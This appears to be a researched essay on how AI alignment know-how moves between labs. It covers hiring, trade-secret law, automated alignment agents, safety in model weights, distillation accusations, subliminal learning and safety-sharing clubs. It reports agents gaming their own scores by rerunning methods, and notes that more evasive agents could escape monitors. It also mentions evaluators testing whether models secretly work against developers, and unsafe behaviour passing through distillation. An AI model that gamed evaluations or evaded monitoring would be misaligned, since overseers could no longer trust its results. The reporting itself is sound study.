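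The most direct way to get another lab's know-how is to hire someone who has it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning future AI systems much more capable than people, left in May 2024 over safety disagreements. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that Leike joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work, including automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalisation (training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision).

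Several others have moved since then. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went from alignment work there to Anthropic in 2024 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win*, 2026). He soon moved again, to a start-up founded by another former OpenAI executive (Goldman, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, 2025). In January 2026 Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*).

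Dylan Scandinaro moved in the other direction, leaving a safety role at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, according to *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*. In July 2026 OpenAI announced the departure of another senior safety and policy executive, and *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) noted that several former staff had already gone to Anthropic.

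These reports cover well-known people and don't show how much know-how went with them. Some may have gone with Leike. In 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents did research on weak-to-strong training, combining two of the topics he had joined the company to work on. But OpenAI had published a paper on weak-to-strong training in 2023, so Anthropic could have got the idea from there.

California, where both companies have their headquarters, gives employers little power to stop such moves. Its law voids most non-compete clauses, with exceptions such as those for people who sell a business. Since 2024 it has also barred employers from trying to enforce these clauses, even if the employee signed the contract in another state. Britain allows reasonable non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff from joining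 competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. Google was in effect paying these staff to delay imitation by competitors.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A researcher who takes a file of training settings to a new employer may therefore end up in court. The law doesn't stop people from using their general skill or competitors from making the same discovery independently. Some states also let an employer block a job move on the grounds that the employee would inevitably use its secrets, but California courts do not.

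In California's best-known recent trade secret case, the self-driving car company Waymo accused an engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before leaving for a venture that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. It's much easier to prove that someone copied files than that they remembered how to recognise a failing experiment, so the law best protects know-how that a lab has written down. Protection of tacit know-how depends mostly on how hard it is to learn and whether staff choose to stay. *Defacto and Deeded Intellectual Property* (Zucker and Darby, 2014) counts natural excludability and secrecy as "defacto" intellectual property, in contrast to patents and other formally recorded rights.

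Know-how can also move without anyone changing jobs. Half of the twelve transfers of laser know-how followed earlier exchanges of information between the same laboratories, and nearly every laboratory preferred to help those that could offer something in return. Zucker and colleagues treat articles written jointly by a firm's scientists and outside discoverers as a sign that the firm has acquired tacit knowledge. By that measure, work on the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind probably transferred tacit knowledge between them. Anthropic's fellowship programme, which funds outside researchers to work on its safety projects, and arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside labs may also transfer such knowledge.

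### Why a team is close to a private good

A researcher's time is rival, but skills are non-rival because teaching them doesn't use them up. If a researcher teaches ten colleagues to spot reward gaming, all eleven can do it, and those who stay keep the skill when the teacher leaves for a competitor.

Teaching also takes time. One of the laser's inventors, who travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, told Collins that demands for talks and conference appearances had halted development work for a year. The British laboratory that knew most about the laser became less accessible as enquiries grew. Know-how that takes weeks of personal contact to pass on is therefore hard to share with everybody, even if its holders want to.

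A team is both rival and excludable, which makes it close to a private good, and pay is its price. Suppose that a researcher's know-how is worth $3 million a year to one lab and $2 million to its closest rival. The rival will offer up to $2 million, so the first lab has to pay at least that and keeps at most $1 million of the value. If the know-how is worth the same to both, competition between them could give the researcher nearly all of it. (These figures are invented.)

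A rival that hires a trained researcher pays the researcher for the skill, not the lab that spent years on the training. The economist Gary Becker concluded in the 1960s that firms in a competitive labour market won't pay for training that is equally useful to other employers. Labs do pay for some, because researchers learn while doing work the lab needs anyway. But a lab that expects to lose its staff has less reason to let them spend a month teaching others. Non-compete clauses, where they are legal, would give labs more reason to allow this.

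### Can AI agents make know-how copyable?

If an AI agent can do the work of an alignment researcher, its owner can run many copies at once, and computing time becomes the main limit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic supported, is the fullest test so far. It covered ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

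For each fault, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to fix a small open model. They repeatedly went through the same steps:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper that describes the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checks the code. The method may not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the paper may not leave out anything a reader would need to reproduce it.
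4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores it.
5. The agent posts the result and the code for the others to read.

The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the method closes. For each benchmark b it is

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5. One that closes 90%, 60% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores zero, so agents couldn't do well by neglecting one of the tests. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

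The best method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

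Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the literature survey and the processors used for training. Eight hours of a person's work cost $1,200, at the $150 an hour the project paid. But the comparison favours the agents, because they could test a method and improve it, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved a score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average.

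Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. This may be the most relevant result for tacit know-how, because if experienced researchers have a feel for what to try first, it didn't help here.

The agents also worked almost entirely from written records, since every attempt began as a new session and an agent knew only what it could read in its notes and the shared files. When the researchers stopped agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. These were single runs, so the differences may partly be chance. Still, written descriptions seem to have worked far better for these agents than for the physicists in 1971. The agents reading them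 were copies of the same model, with the same background skill, and they also had the code.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and around 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Tulu 3, by comparison, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the scores covered only the ten faults. The agent could choose the training data but not the training method, so the experiment didn't test whether it could plan the order of a lab's training stages.

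Some of the know-how therefore stayed with people, who chose the faults, checked the benchmarks and decided which side effects to measure. Those choices mattered a great deal because improvements from training against a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests. The researchers didn't check whether the fixes would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

The monitors found agents gaming their own scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a better result by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts, but warned that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

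Research is harder to automate when its results can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results people struggle to judge, so automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A team that could recognise such errors would have know-how that the August study didn't automate, and a rival would still have to hire people who have it.

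Where automation does work, the know-how becomes partly public. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, and in *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already released an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy. Anyone can download these agents, but running them requires a capable model. A large lab can use its own model, so it may get nearly the full value for the cost of computing. A smaller developer would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic, which can set the price and refuse customers. For that developer, the know-how would change from a private good held by skilled people to a club good controlled by another company.

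## Does safety travel with a model's weights?

Much of what an alignment team knows ends up in its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the result of the team's work without needing the team. But the weights also contain the model's abilities, which the lab sells.

### Why a rival can't take only the safety

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic until it has a probability for each possible next token. Much of that arithmetic is multiplication by large grids of weights. If x is the list of numbers that enters one such step, the step computes

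y = Wx

and passes y on. Safety training changes the entries of W. If W₀ is the grid before safety training and ΔW is the change, the finished model uses

W = W₀ + ΔW

for everything it does, from refusing to help with a weapon to fixing a spreadsheet. No separate part of the file contains the good behaviour.

A lab that has both versions can subtract one's weights from the other's to get ΔW. But ΔW, like Anthropic's linear probe, would be useless in another lab's model, whose internal numbers are different. Researchers can sometimes see traces of safety training inside a model. For example, *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites work that found a single direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to refusing a request. That direction is also specific to one model.

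A lab that shares safety-tuned weights also shares the product its customers pay for. Labs would have less to lose from sharing safety if it could be separated from the rest of the model.

### Renting a model and owning a copy

A lab with closed weights keeps them on its own servers and sells access to the model. The model's safe behaviour comes with that access, so it is a club good. The lab can also correct a mistake for all its customers at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm.

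Anyone can download open weights, run them and change them. When Casper and his colleagues wrote, people were downloading one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b, more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Casper and his colleagues also cite estimates that open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

An open model is a public good, and so is whatever safety training its maker gave it. A start-up with no alignment team can download the model and get well-tested behaviour for free. However, later training can weaken the model's safeguards, even unintentionally. The maker also can't exclude careless or malicious users, so how much the safety training lowers the risk depends partly on what users do with the model.

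### Making safety last after release

The most durable safeguard so far may be to leave gaps in what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw all the data. Others saw data that had gone through a filter with up to two stages:

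1. A program searched each document for terms from a list that an AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed only those that it judged to be about hazardous biology.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of the documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

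The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about hazardous biology without multiple-choice options to compare, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards did. The models also still lacked the material after ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, which matters because many people adapt open models for innocent reasons.

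Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 hazardous-biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. A second technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material and helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology texts to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them, perhaps because the texts exposed the models to the vocabulary.

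The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the questions tested knowledge of background facts rather than the ability to make anything dangerous. The 2026 review by Casper and colleagues found that filtering out a whole field of science seems to give lasting protection, but filtering to reduce toxic language or to make a model refuse harmful requests doesn't. A plausible reason is that removing text can keep a model from learning a fact, but it's hard to think of any text whose removal would make it refuse.

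O'Brien and colleagues released the code, data and models from *Deep Ignorance*, so any developer that trains a model from scratch can use the method at little cost. Leading companies share much less. Several said in 2025 that they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a lab with closed weights could give only trusted customers' models access to a database of the missing knowledge. The lab could charge separately for that access.

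### How closed weights stop being closed

A lab can release a model's weights, someone can steal them, or a rival can imitate the model without them. The lab decides whether to release the weights, and it can't undo a release. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers release models in stages, starting with limited access, so they can look for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

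A thief gets the same file that a download would provide. The stolen model would start out with its safety training intact, but the thief could change it. The thief wouldn't have the classifiers that run alongside the model, or any later corrections. Sharing weights with a limited group can also give a developer little control over them. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights appeared on a public forum about a week later. LLaMA had little safety training because Meta built it as a base for research rather than as a chatbot.

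Distilling a model requires only its answers, which anyone with access to the model can collect by sending it many prompts. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid distilling Claude into a competitor's model.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Imitators can therefore start copying a new model within a day of its release.

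OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a US House committee. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on abilities that American labs had developed.

The claimed volumes then grew. A later accusation against Alibaba involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for five companies:

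| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access and collect transcripts.

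These numbers don't measure how much the companies learned. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Those customers were benefiting directly from Claude's safety training. The two companies also saved some of the exchanges for training.

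The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI (Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)). The accused companies don't seem to have responded to Anthropic's figures in detail.

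The figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and the company has used the accusations to argue for export controls it already supported. But in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of copying American models since at least late 2024. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies may have relied partly on the labs' data, so this is only partly independent support.

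American companies have also used other people's work. Computer Weekly points out that critics accuse the same labs of training on data without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data.

Labs have made copying harder, partly by working together. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. The summary also makes it harder for customers to check the reasoning for signs of cheating. Safeguards against misuse can protect a lab's investment too. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards kept interfering, and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

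### Do copies inherit the safe behaviour?

Just Security includes safety among the costs that copiers avoid. A copier could avoid that cost by doing without safety, so it is free-riding on another lab's alignment only if it gets the safety for free.

Anthropic wrote in February that copied models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". This must be true of the classifiers and account checks on Anthropic's servers. It's less obviously true of behaviour that Anthropic trained into Claude itself, because copiers train their models on Claude's answers, which could pass on some of that behaviour. The September report doesn't give measurements of how the copies behave.

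The best-known experiments on what a student model picks up from a teacher concern subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the set-up:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They give the teacher short lists of numbers and ask it to continue them.
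3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They take a fresh copy of the same model, the student, and train it on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal, although the training data contains no mention of animals. The strength of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, students trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats named cats 3% of the time when training could change every weight, and 87% of the time when it could change the model only through a rank-1 adapter, which is very restricted.

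In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is an accident of adapters made with LoRA, the usual method, and disappears when training can change all the weights. They also found it fragile. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng's team later found that training all the weights also passes on the preference if there is far more data. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of adapters, but a hidden trait that depends so much on the settings is a poor way to pass on safety.

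### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. Here is a simplified version. Let T be the small change in the weights that would make the original model behave like the teacher. For a given prompt, this changes the model's outputs by about JT, where J is a table of how much each output moves when each weight changes slightly. The student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step, of size η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. In the simplest case, this step changes its weights by

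S = η JᵀJT

To find out whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

T · S = η‖JT‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers can therefore also move the student towards loving owls. But the argument only works if both models start from the same weights. In a different model the weights have different roles, so a step that imitates the teacher's numbers might not move it towards loving owls.

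Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined this more closely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models and thousands of training runs. They counted a run as a success if the student became more likely to name the animal than any of the comparison students, which were trained on ordinary numbers.

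| How the student differed from the teacher | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually tiny. In some of the models tested, much of the signal was how often each number appeared. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the rest of the signal transfers less strongly between different models because it depends on features of the model that produced the text.

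Hidden transfer of abilities also seems to depend on the starting model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that was good at counting letters. A student that started from the same original model gained 16.8 percentage points in accuracy from the teacher's answers to 11,000 prompts. A student built on a different model, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its comparison student's 9.3%. The Nemotron student reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting. If rivals gain Claude's coding ability, they probably do so by collecting answers about coding, not through a hidden signal.

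### What ordinary answers carry

Copiers train on ordinary answers, which contain much more that a student model could learn from than random numbers do. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether answers to science questions could pass on an attitude to harm. They trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when this helped it do its job, and another to avoid such harm. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained smaller models from other families or generations on one version's answers or the other's.

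The students faced workplace scenarios in which they could reach a goal only by risking harm to someone. A student built on IBM's Granite avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. For a student based on an older Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so the gap was about 75% as large for Granite and about 88% as large for the older Qwen model.

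That would be a high spillover share for a safety trait, and it counts against the claim that copies inherit only ability. But with teachers based on a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed from one another. The cautious students also became somewhat less willing to act when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned was general caution. Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on two tests of refusing harmful requests, but their teachers barely differed on those tests, so the students had almost no difference to inherit.

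Other evidence suggests that refusals are harder to copy. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that refused almost every time a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behavior. Some students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for each next token picked up much more, but a rival that buys access to a closed model usually sees only the text. A model likewise refuses to help with a chemical weapon only when somebody asks, and such requests will seldom appear in a collection of coding problems.

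Comparisons of distilled models with ordinary ones have produced mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher agreed with stereotypes more often than models with standard instruction training (10.5% against 4.9% on harmless prompts). The distilled models leaked private information less often but refused far more harmless questions about ethics. These comparisons show that distillation changes behaviour, but not how much of the change came from the teacher.

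### How far a rival can free-ride on alignment

A rival that trains its own base model on another lab's coding answers can't count on getting that lab's alignment too. Its model may pick up some of the other model's general attitudes, but for the rarer behaviours the rival would have to ask for examples, which it could do. Anthropic says that DeepSeek got Claude to grade answers, in effect using it as a free reward model, and to write replies that avoided topics censored in China. The second case also shows that a copier can use a model to teach rules that the model's maker never chose.

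The campaigns that Anthropic described mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which are abilities customers pay for. There is little sign that the companies also tried to collect Claude's refusals. Any rival that did would still have to test the resulting model for safety, and developers usually test distilled models only for ability.

Free-riding on alignment is easier for developers that start from the same open model. If one developer improves its version's behaviour and sells access, a second could train on the answers and might get more of the improvement than the text contains. The second developer could also inherit faults this way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour passed from one AI agent to another through filtered data, and that its rate rose by 34.3 percentage points in one test. The effect varied a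 lot between training runs, so a developer that relied on another company's alignment wouldn't know what it had inherited until it tested its own model.

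## What is shared among some labs and withheld from others?

Labs that try to stop rivals from copying their models also share safety information, usually about attacks, with a few chosen rivals. They keep it from everyone else, which makes it a club good. James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs helps explain how many members such a club should have.

### When a club should stop growing

Buchanan's best-known example is a swimming pool. It costs about the same to build for ten families as for fifty, so each new member lowers everybody else's share of the cost but also makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep admitting people until the added crowding from the next one would outweigh what the others would save in fees.

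Here is a simple version. A pool costs F a year, n members split the cost equally, and each of them would pay k to avoid sharing the pool with one more person. The total burden on each member is

F/n + k(n − 1)

which is lowest when n = √(F/k). If the pool costs £10,000 and k is £4, the best size is 50 members, each of whom bears £396. With 25 members, or with 100, each would bear £496. (These figures are invented.) Buchanan's full theory also lets the members choose how big a pool to build.

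Safety information is non-rival, so the labs in a club that shares it don't have less of it when another lab joins. The main drawbacks of adding a member are the risk of a leak and the loss of competitive edge. If each member has a 5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others, a club of six has a 26% chance of at least one leak and a club of twenty has a 64% chance.

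How much competitive edge a lab loses depends on what it shares. A rival that learns of a jailbreak can fix a fault that most customers never noticed, but a method that makes models more reliable could win the rival new customers. The best club for sharing threat information is therefore probably larger than the best club for sharing alignment methods, which may be a single lab if the method is very valuable.

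Members also contribute information more than money. A lab with hundreds of millions of users sees many attacks, so it has more to share than a start-up, which sees few but may need the information more.

Unlike members of a swimming club, members of a safety club can be harmed by the models of labs they exclude. They may therefore want to admit a careless lab even if it contributes nothing.

### Seven arrangements

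Since 2025, labs have made or discussed at least seven arrangements for sharing safety information with selected outsiders.

| Arrangement | Who gets the information | Does it cover alignment methods? | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Six member companies | Mostly threats, perhaps some defences | The Forum's own reports |
| Cross-evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, then the public | No, test results | Public results |
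| Sharing on distillation, reported April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | No, only threats | Unnamed sources |
| Cross-testing talks, reported September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | No, faults in each other's models | Unnamed sources |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Undecided | No, rules for tests, audits and incident reports | OpenAI confirmed work on a standards body; details come from unnamed sources |
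| White House Accord, September 2026 | Each company's own auditor | No, checks on safety controls | White House statements |
| OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, November 2026 | Four outside organisations | Yes, in part | OpenAI's announcement |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies in the first stage as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

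- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it, including details of who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Alignment methods aren't on the list, but the shared information can still help with alignment. Members may use it for nine safety purposes, including generating training data that fixes known safety gaps. A rival could therefore use a report of a new jailbreak directly in its safety training. Members may not use the information for anything else, but this limit is as hard to enforce as the non-commercial licence on BeaverTails.

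By May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum didn't describe the protocols, which may include some defensive methods. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle questions about biology and hacking whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses.

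The Forum says the sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples and no figures for what each company contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether some members take much more than they give. The Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear a competitive disadvantage, a lawsuit or a penalty from a regulator.

The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and the Chinese labs were not among the original six companies. Chinese labs would be hard to admit because several members accuse them of copying the members' models.

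### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published what they found. The companies shared results rather than training methods. If Anthropic found a fault in an OpenAI model, OpenAI still had to work out how to fix it. Every other developer could also read the published results.

The two companies tested only models that had already been publicly released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared more attention from regulators if they had used unreleased ones. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that neither company would want to show a competitor its next product.

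Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation. This is an unusually easy case for a club, because a lab that passes on the signs of a copying campaign gives up almost no advantage over the other members, and all of them protect their lead over companies outside. This sharing also has little to do with alignment, since it mainly protects the models' commercial value.

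OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding deal to test each other's models again, according to a report by The Information that Rai (2026) summarises in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Each company would access the other's commercial models through the usual developer interface, and neither would keep data from the tests. The companies hadn't completed the deal by 22 September.

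The rule against keeping data makes sense for companies that worry about distillation, because a thorough safety test collects thousands of a model's answers, just as an attempt to copy the model does. But testers who must delete their transcripts can't recheck them when they learn about a new kind of fault.

### A standards body and a White House accord

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other leading companies on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies named in that title had started talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

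The details come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It does not seem to have launched by early December. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but that nobody has said what enforcement powers the new body would have.

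The planned watchdog's work would include supporting outside tests of models before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, and setting qualifications for auditors. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the working group disagrees about whether the watchdog should also test models itself. Some members think CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test models thoroughly. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to reach an industry consensus first.

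A body like this could publish a standard for testing models, which would be a public good because any developer could follow it. It could also certify auditors, and certification would be excludable because the body would decide which auditors qualify. Neither would require a lab to explain how it trains its models.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Trump administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge under which they agreed to outside evaluation. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use for behavior such as attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an external auditor and set up a board committee to review its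 compliance.

Officials met representatives of all six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. The companies agreed to hire their auditors, form their internal teams and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold their first board reviews by then.

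These commitments would let an auditor see inside each company but wouldn't require the companies to share anything with one another. OpenAI could meet every deadline without learning how Google monitors its models. The companies might still share information informally at the meetings, though the White House statement doesn't mention this.

### Evaluators inside the lab

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will study its models from the inside. Depending on the work, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

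- Apollo Research will assess whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are training, to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults.

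Of the seven arrangements, this one gives outsiders the closest view of alignment methods. The theory of clubs helps explain why OpenAI would show them to METR but not to Google. METR doesn't sell a competing model, so OpenAI loses little competitive edge by giving it access. The remaining risk is a leak. Contracts can reduce that risk but can't remove it, because some evaluators work with several labs and may carry know-how between them.

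OpenAI expects the assessments to lead to public reports. Goodfire will also publish findings, although it is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Rivals may therefore learn which faults the evaluators found and perhaps roughly how OpenAI dealt with them, without getting the code or data.

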